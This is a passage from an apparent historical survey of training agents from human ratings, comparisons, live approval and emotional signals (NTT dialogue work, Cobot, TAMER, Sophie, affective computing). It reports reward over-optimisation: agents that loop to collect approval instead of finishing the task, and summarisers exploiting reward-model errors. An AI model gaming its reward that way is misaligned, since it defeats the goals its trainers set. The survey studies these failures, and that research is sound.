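### Conversations with an attentive listener

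SPoT's judges rated one turn at a time, and the content of the turn was already fixed. A group at the Japanese telephone company NTT wanted to build a listening agent, a program that lets people talk about themselves and feel heard. Success was harder to define for such a conversation, because it has no task, such as finding the right train or restaurant, whose completion could be rewarded.

For *Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues recorded listening-oriented conversations between people over text chat. Ten listeners and 37 speakers held 1,260 conversations of about ten minutes each. The speaker picked one of 20 topics, such as food, pets or work, and the listener's job was to make it easy for the speaker to talk. Annotators then labelled every sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as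 a greeting, a question about a habit or the disclosure of a preference.

A woman who had not taken part in the conversations rated each one from 1 to 7 for how well she would have felt heard if she had been the speaker. Meguro and colleagues did not use the speakers' own ratings because two people who give the same score may not be equally satisfied. A single rater's scores would at least be consistent.

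Their first system gave every action the rating of its whole conversation, and the reward for an action in a given state was the average of the ratings it had received there. A second reward encouraged the acts that human listeners were most likely to choose at that point. The policy produced only dialogue acts, so 16 people wrote imaginary conversations to fit its output, and three judges rated the conversations.

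| Source of the dialogue acts | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 6.07 |
| Real conversations | 5.22 |
| Policy with both rewards | 3.76 |
| Random choice | 2.67 |
| Policy without the satisfaction reward | 1.16 |

The last policy kept greeting the speaker, because in the recordings a greeting usually follows another greeting. The ratings therefore helped a great deal, although the policy that used them still did much worse than a few hand-written rules. The test probably favoured the rules, since people found it easy to write natural conversations around their predictable output. *Wizard of Oz evaluation of listening-oriented dialogue control using POMDP* reports that the policy also satisfied real users better than other statistical methods did, in a test where a hidden person helped run the system.

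### A reward that reproduces the order

*Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012), by three members of the NTT group, proposed using the ratings differently. Their Japanese paper from the same year, *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains the problem most clearly. A harsh annotator may give a conversation 3 where a lenient one gives 6, even if they agree about which conversations are better. If the ratings are used as rewards, these two annotators' ratings produce different policies. In the doctoral thesis *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*, Sugiyama (2016) adds that ratings only rank conversations, so summing them as if they were amounts is not justified.

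Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need ratings, but it assumes that all its examples are equally good. Researchers would have to discard the mediocre conversations, which would leave little data, and the program could not learn to distinguish a tolerable conversation from a terrible one.

The 2012 method looks for a reward that puts the conversations in the same order as the annotator did. The state s is the speaker's latest dialogue act, and the action a is the listener's response. The unknown reward θ(s, s′) depends on how the speaker moves from one act to the next, so with 32 acts there are up to 1,024 numbers to learn. The value of a response looks two steps ahead:

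Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [θ(s, s′) + γ max Σ P(s″|s′, a′) θ(s′, s″)]

P is the probability of the speaker's next act, the first sum covers the possible next acts s′, the second covers the acts s″ after that, and the maximum is over the listener's next response a′. Suppose the speaker has just stated a fact. If the listener asks a question, the speaker reveals a preference (reward 1) 60% of the time and otherwise states another fact (reward 0), so the expected immediate reward is 0.6. If the best next response is worth 0.5 after a preference and 0.6 after a fact, the expected future value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. Without discounting (γ = 1), asking the question has a value of 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14.

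The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. Calculate Q from the current reward.
2. Score every conversation by adding up Q over its turns.
3. Find all pairs that the scores put in the wrong order, compared with the annotator's ratings.
4. For each of these pairs, adjust θ to raise the score of the better-rated conversation and lower the score of the other.

The procedure stops when the share of correctly ordered pairs no longer improves. Sugiyama and colleagues used only pairs whose ratings were at least two points apart, since a one-point difference might reflect a whim.

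This loss differs from the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used five years later. Call the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other its lead. The table shows how strongly a single pair changes the scores under each method. (The 2012 method applies the same correction to every wrongly ordered pair, here set to 1.)

| Lead of the preferred item | RankBoost (2001) | Order only (2012) | Bradley-Terry (2017) |
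|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.12 |

RankBoost gives a lot of weight to a pair that is badly out of order, so one careless judgement can have a large effect. The 2012 method gives a pair no weight once the preferred conversation scores higher, however narrowly. Bradley-Terry keeps widening a narrow lead and never gives a single pair very much weight.

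The difference matters most when people disagree. If six judges in ten prefer A to B, a Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing A. The 2012 updates correct the scores whenever a judge preferred the dialogue with the lower score. That applies to four judges when A leads and six when B leads, so the scores end up about level and don't show that most people preferred A. Multiplying all the 2012 rewards by ten would also leave every pair in the same order, so the size of a lead doesn't indicate how confident anyone should be.

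The two methods also score sequences differently. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length by adding up the predicted rewards for the steps in each. Sugiyama and colleagues added up two-step forecasts over entire conversations of varying length, so a long conversation could score well just by having more turns.

### Almost as good as a second annotator

The group now had ratings from two outside annotators for 1,259 of the conversations. In their main test, they trained the reward on one annotator's ratings and checked it against the other's, using different conversations for training and checking. In a second test, they kept only conversations that the two had rated within one point of each other, which left 711 by the paper's counts.

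They compared the method with using the ratings themselves as rewards and with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which could use only the conversations rated 4 or higher. The table gives correlations with the ratings, as well as the average ratings of the 15 conversations each method scored highest and the 15 it scored lowest. A good method has a high first average and a low second one.

| Method | Correlation, all | Top 15, all | Bottom 15, all | Correlation, agreed | Top 15, agreed | Bottom 15, agreed |
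|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from order | 0.200 | 4.66 | 3.46 | 0.363 | 5.06 | 3.86 |
| Ratings used as rewards | 0.069 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.218 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | −0.001 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 0.285 | 4.66 | 3.93 |
| The other annotator | 0.211 | 4.90 | 2.86 | 0.817 | 6.80 | 1.33 |

On all the data, the learned reward's correlation with an annotator's ratings was 0.200, almost as high as the 0.211 between the two annotators. The learned reward also ordered significantly more pairs correctly than either alternative. Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that it might substitute for a human evaluator.

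The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the human standard was so low. Where the annotators agreed, the reward reached a correlation of only 0.363, against 0.817 between the annotators. The researchers had picked these conversations for their similar ratings, which exaggerates the gap. But a good evaluator should do best on clear cases, and the reward did not reflect much of what both annotators saw in them. It was also worse at identifying bad conversations in this group than a reward taken directly from the ratings. With only 111 test conversations in this condition, chance could move a correlation by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

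The correlation was probably low partly because the reward had no access to the words. A kind question and a tactless one could both count as a question about a habit, whereas the annotators read the whole text. The training data may also have contributed. Conversations between people rarely go very badly, so the researchers added 200 random sequences of dialogue acts and gave them the lowest rating. Judging by the number of pairs in each data set, comparisons between a real conversation and a random sequence probably made up more than half of the training pairs. The reward could rank most of these pairs correctly by learning to recognize a normal conversation, which is little help in telling a good listener from a mediocre one.

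Nobody talked to a system trained on this reward. The researchers assumed that a policy would produce conversations like the ones its reward scored highest, so they used the average rating of the top 15 to predict how people would rate the policy. That prediction could be too high if the policy over-optimised the reward. In the 2012 papers, the researchers planned a test with live users, and Sugiyama still listed one as future work in 2016.

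### How much two judges agree

The two NTT annotators put only 63.2% of pairs in the same order, and guessing would give 50%. Comparing order removes the effect of harsh and lenient marking, and the researchers had left out pairs with similar ratings, so the annotators must have disagreed about which conversations were better. Sugiyama and colleagues noticed that many conversations had received opposite ratings, such as 2 and 6. They suggest that small differences in the annotators' criteria had large effects because nearly all the conversations were reasonably good. Converting ratings into an order corrects for different scales, but these were apparently a smaller problem here than disagreement about quality.

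Ziegler and colleagues report a similar figure for their 2019 language-model experiments. When they picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time. But random guessing would give only 25% agreement, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

A common correction for chance divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. This gives (0.632 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.26, for the NTT annotators and (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, for Ziegler and his co-authors. By this measure, Ziegler and his co-authors seem to agree far more. But if one option is really the best, every judge finds it with the same probability, and mistakes fall evenly on the other options, then the uncorrected rates of 0.632 and 0.6 both imply that a judge finds the best option about 76% of the time.

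The tasks also differed. The NTT annotators rated ten-minute conversations one at a time, and the researchers later inferred preferences from ratings that clearly differed. Ziegler and his co-authors compared short texts side by side, many of them nearly equal in quality, in a task they had designed themselves. They agreed with hired raters less often than with one another, at 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Together, the two figures show at most that a reward model has to learn from judges who often contradict each other, whether they give ratings or make comparisons.

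### Ratings or comparisons

El Asri and colleagues argued in 2016 that ratings are preferable because they take less effort. Rating 100 dialogues takes 100 decisions, while comparing every pair of them takes 4,950. They added that ratings provide extra information, because the judge implicitly compares each dialogue with all the others.

Counting every possible pair overstates the saving, because no method needs a judgement on all of them. The length of the material matters more. Comparing two short clips takes seconds, but comparing two conversations means reading both before making a single decision, so El Asri and colleagues have a good point about conversations.

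The usual argument for comparisons is that people score inconsistently, as Ziegler and colleagues found before they stopped using scores. Their tests with artificial judges also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as perfectly accurate scores.

Christiano and colleagues had also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But the experiment in which comparisons beat scores on robotics tasks does not test this, because a program supplied both kinds of judgement without error. They attribute the result to the rewards, which varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. Comparisons can therefore be better for the learning algorithm even if people are perfectly consistent.

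Researchers can collect one kind of judgement and train the model on another. SPoT and the NTT method used people's ratings but learned from the order of those ratings, which kept the judges' work light. Sugiyama and colleagues criticised two earlier methods for requiring too much work from people. One required new judgements in every round of training, and the other required comparisons between individual actions. The NTT method needed one rating per conversation. But converting ratings into pairs creates no new information. The 149,515 training pairs in the main test came from 700 scores, 200 of which the researchers themselves had assigned.

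Converted ratings may also differ from the choices people would have made. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both ratings and direct comparisons of language models' answers. They found that the preferences implied by the ratings often disagreed with the comparisons, for both human and AI judges.

Research published in 2025 did not settle whether ratings or comparisons work better, and developers in 2026 still use both. Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected ratings and comparisons for the same answers to test reward models on matched data. They got their best results by training a model to predict ratings first and then comparisons. Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues studied language models acting as judges, and added superficial features that the judges liked to the worse of two answers. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences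 based on separate scores. A judge comparing two similar answers may be swayed by any visible difference, though the experiment does not show that people do the same.

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argued in the same year that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so the Bradley-Terry formula is not essential. Sugiyama and colleagues had built their method on the same premise. The premise is safest when the reward is only used to select the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, where an action can lead to several outcomes, the sizes of the rewards also matter. For example, the order of three outcomes doesn't determine whether an equal chance of the best and the worst is better than always getting the middle one.

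### Comparisons in robotics and control

Roboticists had a stronger reason to ask for comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag were interested in swarms of robots, where a person can hardly write down a reward or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can often see which of two attempts went better. In 2011 they proposed a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy and the person says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of what the person values and searches for a policy that scores well on this estimate, which the robot demonstrates next.

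People tire quickly, so the choice of demonstration matters. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) compared each new policy with the best so far, and chose the new policy to demonstrate so that whichever of the two the person preferred would have the highest expected value. Suppose the best policy so far is worth 5. Candidate A is certainly worth 5.5, and candidate B, which is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8, has the same average. If the program demonstrates A, the person keeps a policy worth 5.5. It should demonstrate B instead, because the person will keep B if it is worth 8 and the old policy otherwise, for an average of 6.5. In simulations of a weak car climbing a hill and of cancer treatment, a few dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent policy. A 2014 version also estimated how often the person made mistakes.

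Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the judge two short runs that started from the same state. They assumed that the judge had an ideal policy in mind and tended to prefer the run closer to it. Their program kept a probability for every possible ideal policy, updated them after each answer, and used them to choose informative questions. It learned effectively on four benchmark problems, but the answers came from a simulated judge that behaved exactly as they had assumed. The experiments therefore could not show how well the method would work with people.

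Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking questions, but they changed several parts to handle harder tasks. Akrour's and Wilson's methods relied on hand-chosen features, and Akrour's continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, and their robots had dozens of degrees of freedom. Instead of calculating which question would be most valuable, as Akrour did, they used disagreement among their reward models as a rough substitute, although they considered that kind of calculation ideal.

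Akrour had asked people to compare whole attempts. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times the human time. They found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. They aimed for the shortest clips in the range where this was true. A conversation is harder to cut up this way, because a reader often cannot judge a reply without knowing what came before it.

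## Teaching by live approval and correction

People can also teach a system while it is running, by approving or disapproving of what it has just done. Such feedback concerns recent behavior, so it should be easier to link to particular actions than a rating of a whole conversation. But people give it only when they choose to, slightly late, and for their own reasons.

### Cobot

In 2000, several AT&T researchers, including Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh from the NJFun project, ran a learning agent called Cobot in LambdaMOO, an online text community founded in 1990. Members typed to each other in imaginary rooms and acted out gestures with commands such as "hug". Cobot was already in the busiest room, where it answered questions about who talked to whom. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes what happened when the researchers also let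 it act unprompted.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic from sports or politics (four variants), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two members to each other, or start a "roll call" (two variants), a local game in which everyone who agrees with a statement joins in. Members could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Gestures such as hugging or spanking Cobot also counted as feedback but carried less weight.

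Cobot attributed all feedback to its most recent unprompted action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. This rule suited an agent that rarely acted unprompted, but it caused some errors because Cobot also answered questions between these actions. If a member praised an answer, the praise counted toward the last unprompted action, such as a roll call.

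Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate policy for each member and had it act on a mixture of the policies of the members in the room. They expected, correctly, that a few people would do most of the training, and they didn't want those people's tastes to dominate. In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 members, so at most about one action in 20 drew any response. Most members (218) responded 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", responded 594 times.

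For most members, Cobot learned a policy close to random choice. For User M, who loved roll calls, it learned to choose them with probability 0.99. User S gave only 69 responses, but these raised the probability of a comment on the room from 0.11 to 0.38. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's tastes.

Meanwhile, Cobot's average reward fell as people both rewarded and punished it less. Even Users M and S, whose preferences it had learned, gave less feedback, so the fall did not necessarily mean that learning had failed, as it normally would. Isbell and colleagues suggest that members tired of the novelty, and that satisfied members saw no need to keep responding. The second effect is a problem for a learning algorithm that can't distinguish a contented user's silence from an absent user's. If it counts silence as a reward of zero, it would gradually lower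 its estimate of an action that people still like.

### A virtual dog and a virtual kitchen

Bruce Blumberg's group at the MIT Media Lab borrowed from animal training. Dog trainers often use a clicker, a small device whose sound the dog has learned to associate with food. The trainer does much of the credit assignment by clicking at the exact moment of the right behaviour, and the food can follow later. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg and colleagues (2002) combined such ideas with reinforcement learning to train an animated dog in real time. The dog could learn sequences of actions and link them to spoken commands. However, Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the work included no explicit measure of performance.

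Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, also at the Media Lab, studied the trainers. Earlier systems treated a person's feedback as an ordinary reward, but nobody had checked whether people used it that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned with a standard algorithm, and teachers used the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1. They could also attach a reward to a particular object, but the algorithm ignored which object they chose.

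All but one of the teachers succeeded, but their rewards didn't match the algorithm's assumptions. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was making many mistakes, so its improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because it didn't visibly react to them.

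People also used rewards to say what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. No correct step produces that situation, so they must have meant something like "pick this up". The algorithm applied the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, a reward meant as a hint about the bowl reinforced putting down the eggs.

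Unlike Cobot's users, these teachers responded more as training went on. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, they said they had realised their feedback was helping. Circumstances probably mattered too. The teachers took part in a single session and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie did, while Cobot's users were volunteers who interacted with it for months.

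The remedy was to give each kind of message its own channel. A second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), added a way for teachers to guide Sophie's next action, and a new user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. About 200 people took part in follow-up studies of modified versions of the game. Teachers who had a separate button for encouragement used the reward less to encourage Sophie, so the reward came closer to the evaluation the algorithm was designed to use.

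### TAMER

Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, and his doctoral student Brad Knox at the University of Texas at Austin instead changed how the algorithm treats feedback. In their view, a trainer who disapproves of a move in Tetris has already considered the trouble it will cause later. The feedback is then a full judgment of the move, so the agent has no reason to add up future feedback as it would rewards. They called their method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement".

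The first is a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action *a* in state *s*. TAMER fits this model to examples of the trainer's feedback. It updates the model only when the trainer responds and doesn't count silence as zero, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

The second part allows for reaction time. In a fast task, the agent has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER therefore assumes a probability distribution *f* for the delay between an action and the response to it, and gives each recent action the credit

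c = ∫ f(x) dx

where the integral runs over the interval, measured backwards from the key press, in which that action was under way. For one of their tasks, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose actions last 0.15 seconds and the trainer presses the key just as one ends. That action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The action before it overlaps with the window for 0.1 of its 0.4 seconds and gets a credit of 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. If the feedback is +1 and the model's prediction for this weighted mixture of actions was 0.4, the error is 0.6. TAMER adjusts the model to reduce the error, mostly through the actions with the most credit.

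The third part is the choice of action. TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without looking ahead. It usually needs no random exploration, because a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action will eventually push its predicted feedback below that of another action.

Human feedback gave TAMER agents a fast start, but the ordinary reward was better for reaching the highest level. Nine people trained Tetris agents after two practice runs, and by the third game the agents completed an average of 65.89 lines per game. An earlier method that also learned as it played completed 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other programs eventually completed hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games, while TAMER's trainers mostly stopped after five because they could not improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered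 car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, 19 people trained agents that, on average, beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for about five attempts before it caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

### Why praise can make an agent go in circles

TAMER's reliance on immediate feedback alone turned out to be important. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) examined what happens when an agent adds up predicted feedback over time, using different values of the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 the agent counts only immediate feedback, as in TAMER, and at γ = 1 it weights all future feedback equally.

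The problem arises because people tend to give more positive feedback than negative. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 did so, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive feedback even though their agents could not complete ten lines in a game. As a result, there is often a loop of actions that earns positive feedback overall, whereas reaching the goal ends the feedback.

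Suppose an agent is one step from its goal. Finishing earns 1 point and ends the episode, while walking in a circle earns 0.5 points per step on average. At γ = 0 the agent finishes, because 1 is more than 0.5. If it looks ahead, the circle is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 1.67 at γ = 0.7 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the circle's value is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Knox and Stone called this the problem of positive circuits.

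They first tested it with 19 models of human feedback that TAMER had learned in Mountain Car. At γ = 1, agents trained on every model ended up with the worst possible performance, running out of time before reaching the top. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 models. With every model, though, the agents collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so their poor performance didn't come from a failure to maximise their objective.

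This is a clearer early case of over-optimisation than El Asri and colleagues' appointment scheduler, because Knox and Stone measured the real goal directly. It also predates OpenAI's measurements with summaries by eight years. The loops came from adding up the trainer's feedback and could have occurred even if that feedback had been predicted perfectly, whereas OpenAI's summarisers exploited a reward model's mistakes.

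The trainers had given that feedback to agents that did not look ahead, and might have behaved differently with other agents. Knox and Stone therefore recruited 42 people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a small maze, using a different γ for each of five groups. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The robot was significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but not significantly more likely than at γ = 0.7. The successful trainers at high values of γ gave a larger share of negative feedback, so some people apparently adapted. One wrote that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned models contained a loop with positive total feedback.

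Subtracting a constant to make all feedback negative would stop the loops, but an agent that loses points at every step does best by ending the episode as soon as possible, even in failure. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) reports more success with removing the end of the episode. The agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and can keep earning approval, so it no longer has a reason to avoid finishing. This let agents look ahead successfully in simple tasks. But *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) had found that the positive bias still caused problems when the agent mostly updated its estimates for nearby states, as it would have to in a large task.

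In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes from their agents, but for a different reason. The timing of an ending can reveal the task, which they wanted the agents to learn from people's comparisons.

### Teachers who reply in words

A reward of 1 or −1 conveys very little, but in conversation people usually say what was wrong. *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook, 2016) describes a question-answering program that learned from such replies. In the simulator, a scripted teacher asked a question, the program answered, and the teacher confirmed the answer or supplied the right one. Correct answers also earned a numerical reward half the time.

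The program could learn from the rewards by imitating its own rewarded answers. To learn from the replies, it used forward prediction, a method Jason Weston had introduced earlier that year, which trains a model to predict the teacher's reply. For example, if the program answers "Billy Madison" when asked who acted in *Licence to Kill*, it must have learned something about the film to predict the reply "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton". The table shows the program's accuracy on simple questions about short stories over six rounds of collecting feedback and retraining.

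| Learning from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Replies | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Replies taught the program faster, but then its accuracy collapsed. By the third round it was nearly always right, so it got almost no corrections, and the replies became too uniform to be useful. The next model learned to predict the same reply whatever the answer, so it couldn't choose between answers. Its mistakes then brought in new corrections, it recovered, and the cycle began again. Cobot's success had also reduced its feedback, but in that case because people stopped responding. Giving equal weight to different kinds of reply kept accuracy at about 0.97.

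Li and colleagues then hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to ask questions about films and reply to the program's answers. A program trained on 1,000 questions with known answers got 33.3% of the test questions right. After 10,000 more questions, rewards for all its correct answers raised this to 37.5%. Learning from the replies and by imitation, without any new rewards, raised it to 43.1%, and adding the rewards raised it by only one more percentage point.

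These replies were unusually informative because the people writing them could see the correct answer. The researchers also collected all 10,000 replies in one round and computed the rewards from the known answers. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn from natural replies, but it didn't test whether learning stays stable over repeated rounds with people.

Weston also worked on *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), which collected richer feedback after each turn. People marked a chatbot's response as satisfactory or not, explained in their own words what was wrong, and could supply a better search query or response. The conversation then continued, so they could still judge later responses after a bad one.

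*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) describes a program that started with no language ability. A player had to turn one arrangement of coloured blocks into another by typing instructions in any language. The program offered a ranked list of possible results, and the player picked the intended one. The program then adjusted its weights to make that result more probable for that instruction. This resembles picking the best of several texts to train a reward model, but the player was identifying what the instruction meant, and the program learned from the choice without a reward model.

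One hundred people typed 10,223 instructions. Most used English, one used Polish, and five invented languages. Many adapted to the program by dropping words such as "the", no longer alternating between "remove" and "discard", and becoming more precise. But 22 people taught it no real language. They typed things like "how are you" and finished the game by scrolling, so finishing it didn't show that they had taught the program anything.

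The program did better when it took into account how people choose their words. Suppose it has learned "remove red" and then sees "remove cyan". Because both commands contain "remove", it gives removing red a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan only 0.2. But a sensible speaker who wanted to remove red would probably have typed "remove red" again. Correcting for this changes the probabilities to 0.24 for red and 0.38 for cyan.

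For the ten most successful players, this raised the share of instructions the program got right on its first guess from 48.6% to 52.8%. Across all players, the share rose only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and for inconsistent players the correction sometimes made the program's guesses worse. A model of the teacher therefore helps only if the teacher behaves roughly as the model assumes.

### Feedback as a judgement about what to do

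Preference-based fine-tuning kept TAMER's central component, the model of human judgements. Christiano and colleagues cite Knox's work on learning a reward function from people, but they say its setting is much simpler and its algorithms are less similar to theirs than Akrour's or Wilson's are. The evidence that their method descends from Knox's work is therefore weaker than the evidence that it descends from Akrour's and Wilson's, which they say they follow.

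A later preference-based method replaced the live trainer with people who compare recorded clips, which makes it clear exactly which behaviour each judgement is about. Comparisons also remove the effect of generous trainers, just as they do with lenient annotators. Contractors answer every question they get, so there is no need to interpret the silence of a satisfied trainer. Assistants with thumbs-up buttons still depend on users who choose to respond. Some researchers had hoped to replace button presses with facial expressions.

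Even with comparisons, it remained unclear what a person's judgement means. In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues found that people respond differently to the same action depending on how well the learner has been doing. They proposed treating feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. From 2022, Knox and colleagues raised a similar objection to the standard formula for comparisons, which assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

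Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will be evenly split, but nearly everyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, since the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With regret in place of the totals, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Regret also predicted people's choices better than the totals did in an experiment with a simple delivery game.

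In 2024, Knox and colleagues showed that if people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by total reward, the reward model learns an approximation of the advantage, here measured against the best available action. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A robot that always takes the step with the highest advantage will go straight to the goal, as TAMER would.

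Adding these numbers up can bring back the loops. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the model could also learn 1.5 and −0.5. A step forwards and a step back would then earn 1 point in total, and a robot that values all future reward equally would go back and forth forever. Knox and colleagues found that the mistaken assumption does little harm if developers avoid a pitfall of this kind, but that choosing the action with the highest advantage is simpler and better. They also used this to explain why the usual approach works for language models. Because a whole reply counts as one action, training maximises only that action's score, which is the right way to use an advantage.

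Thomaz and Breazeal had adapted the learner to its teachers, whereas in 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to adapt the teachers to the algorithm. In three studies, they showed people the quantities that a preference model assumes they compare, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question they were asked. Each intervention made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better.

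## Emotional expression as a training signal

People who teach a program by pressing buttons tend to stop after a while, as Cobot's users did, but they keep smiling, frowning and sighing unprompted. A program that could read these reactions would have a steady supply of feedback at no extra effort to the user. It would need sensors and software that can recognise expressions, and the expressions would have to reflect what the person thinks of the program's behaviour.

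### Picard's programme

Picard (1995), in *Affective Computing*, drew on neurological research suggesting that people need emotion to perceive and reason well. She argued that computers with emotional abilities should therefore be better assistants and might also make better decisions. Her 1997 book of the same name developed this into a research programme on machines that recognise emotions, express them and perhaps have something like them. The book includes a chapter on possible harms.

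Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, came close to describing a training signal. She wrote that a machine adapting to its user needs to know when and how to adapt and how much it matters, and that people convey this partly by showing frustration, confusion or dislike. An expression is then feedback on what the machine has just done, but the machine would have to convert it into a number to use it as a reward.

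Much of the early work in Picard's group was about measurement. In a 2010 essay on how the field began, also called *Affective Computing*, Picard recalls reading about the inventor Manfred Clynes, who used a "sentograph" to record how people pressed a fixed button and found characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger. In *Digital Processing of Affective Signals* (1998), Healey and Picard used skin conductivity, breathing and other bodily signals to recognise emotions that a person was expressing on purpose. By 2001 they and Elias Vyzas could tell eight such emotions apart with 81% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing, but only for one person. Raul Fernandez and Picard developed software that sorted drivers' speech into four categories of stress with 61% accuracy on new recordings, against 25% for guessing.

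In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard describes two ways of finding out what users feel. Users can report their feelings, or sensors can detect their expressions while they do something else. A later study of frustration used both methods.

### Predicting a click

In *Automatic prediction of frustration*, Kapoor, Burleson and Picard (2007) tested whether sensors could predict that a child was about to click a button marked "I'm frustrated". Twenty-four pupils aged 12 and 13 tried to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one pole to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An animated character was on the screen as they worked. Ten children clicked "I'm frustrated", five clicked "I need some help" and nine clicked neither.

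A camera located the children's pupils using the reflection that causes red eyes in photographs, and software detected nods, blinks, smiles and mouth movements. The chair recorded posture, the mouse recorded how hard the child gripped it, and a wristband recorded skin conductance, which rises with excitement but does not show whether the excitement is pleasant. The researchers reduced these measurements to 14 numbers per child, averaged over 150 seconds. For children who clicked "I'm frustrated", this was the 150 seconds before the click, and for the others it began 225 seconds into the puzzle.

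They trained a classifier on 23 children, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every child. It classified 19 of the 24 correctly, or 79%. Assigning every child to the larger group would have gotten 14 right, or 58%. Two standard methods got 16 and 17 right.

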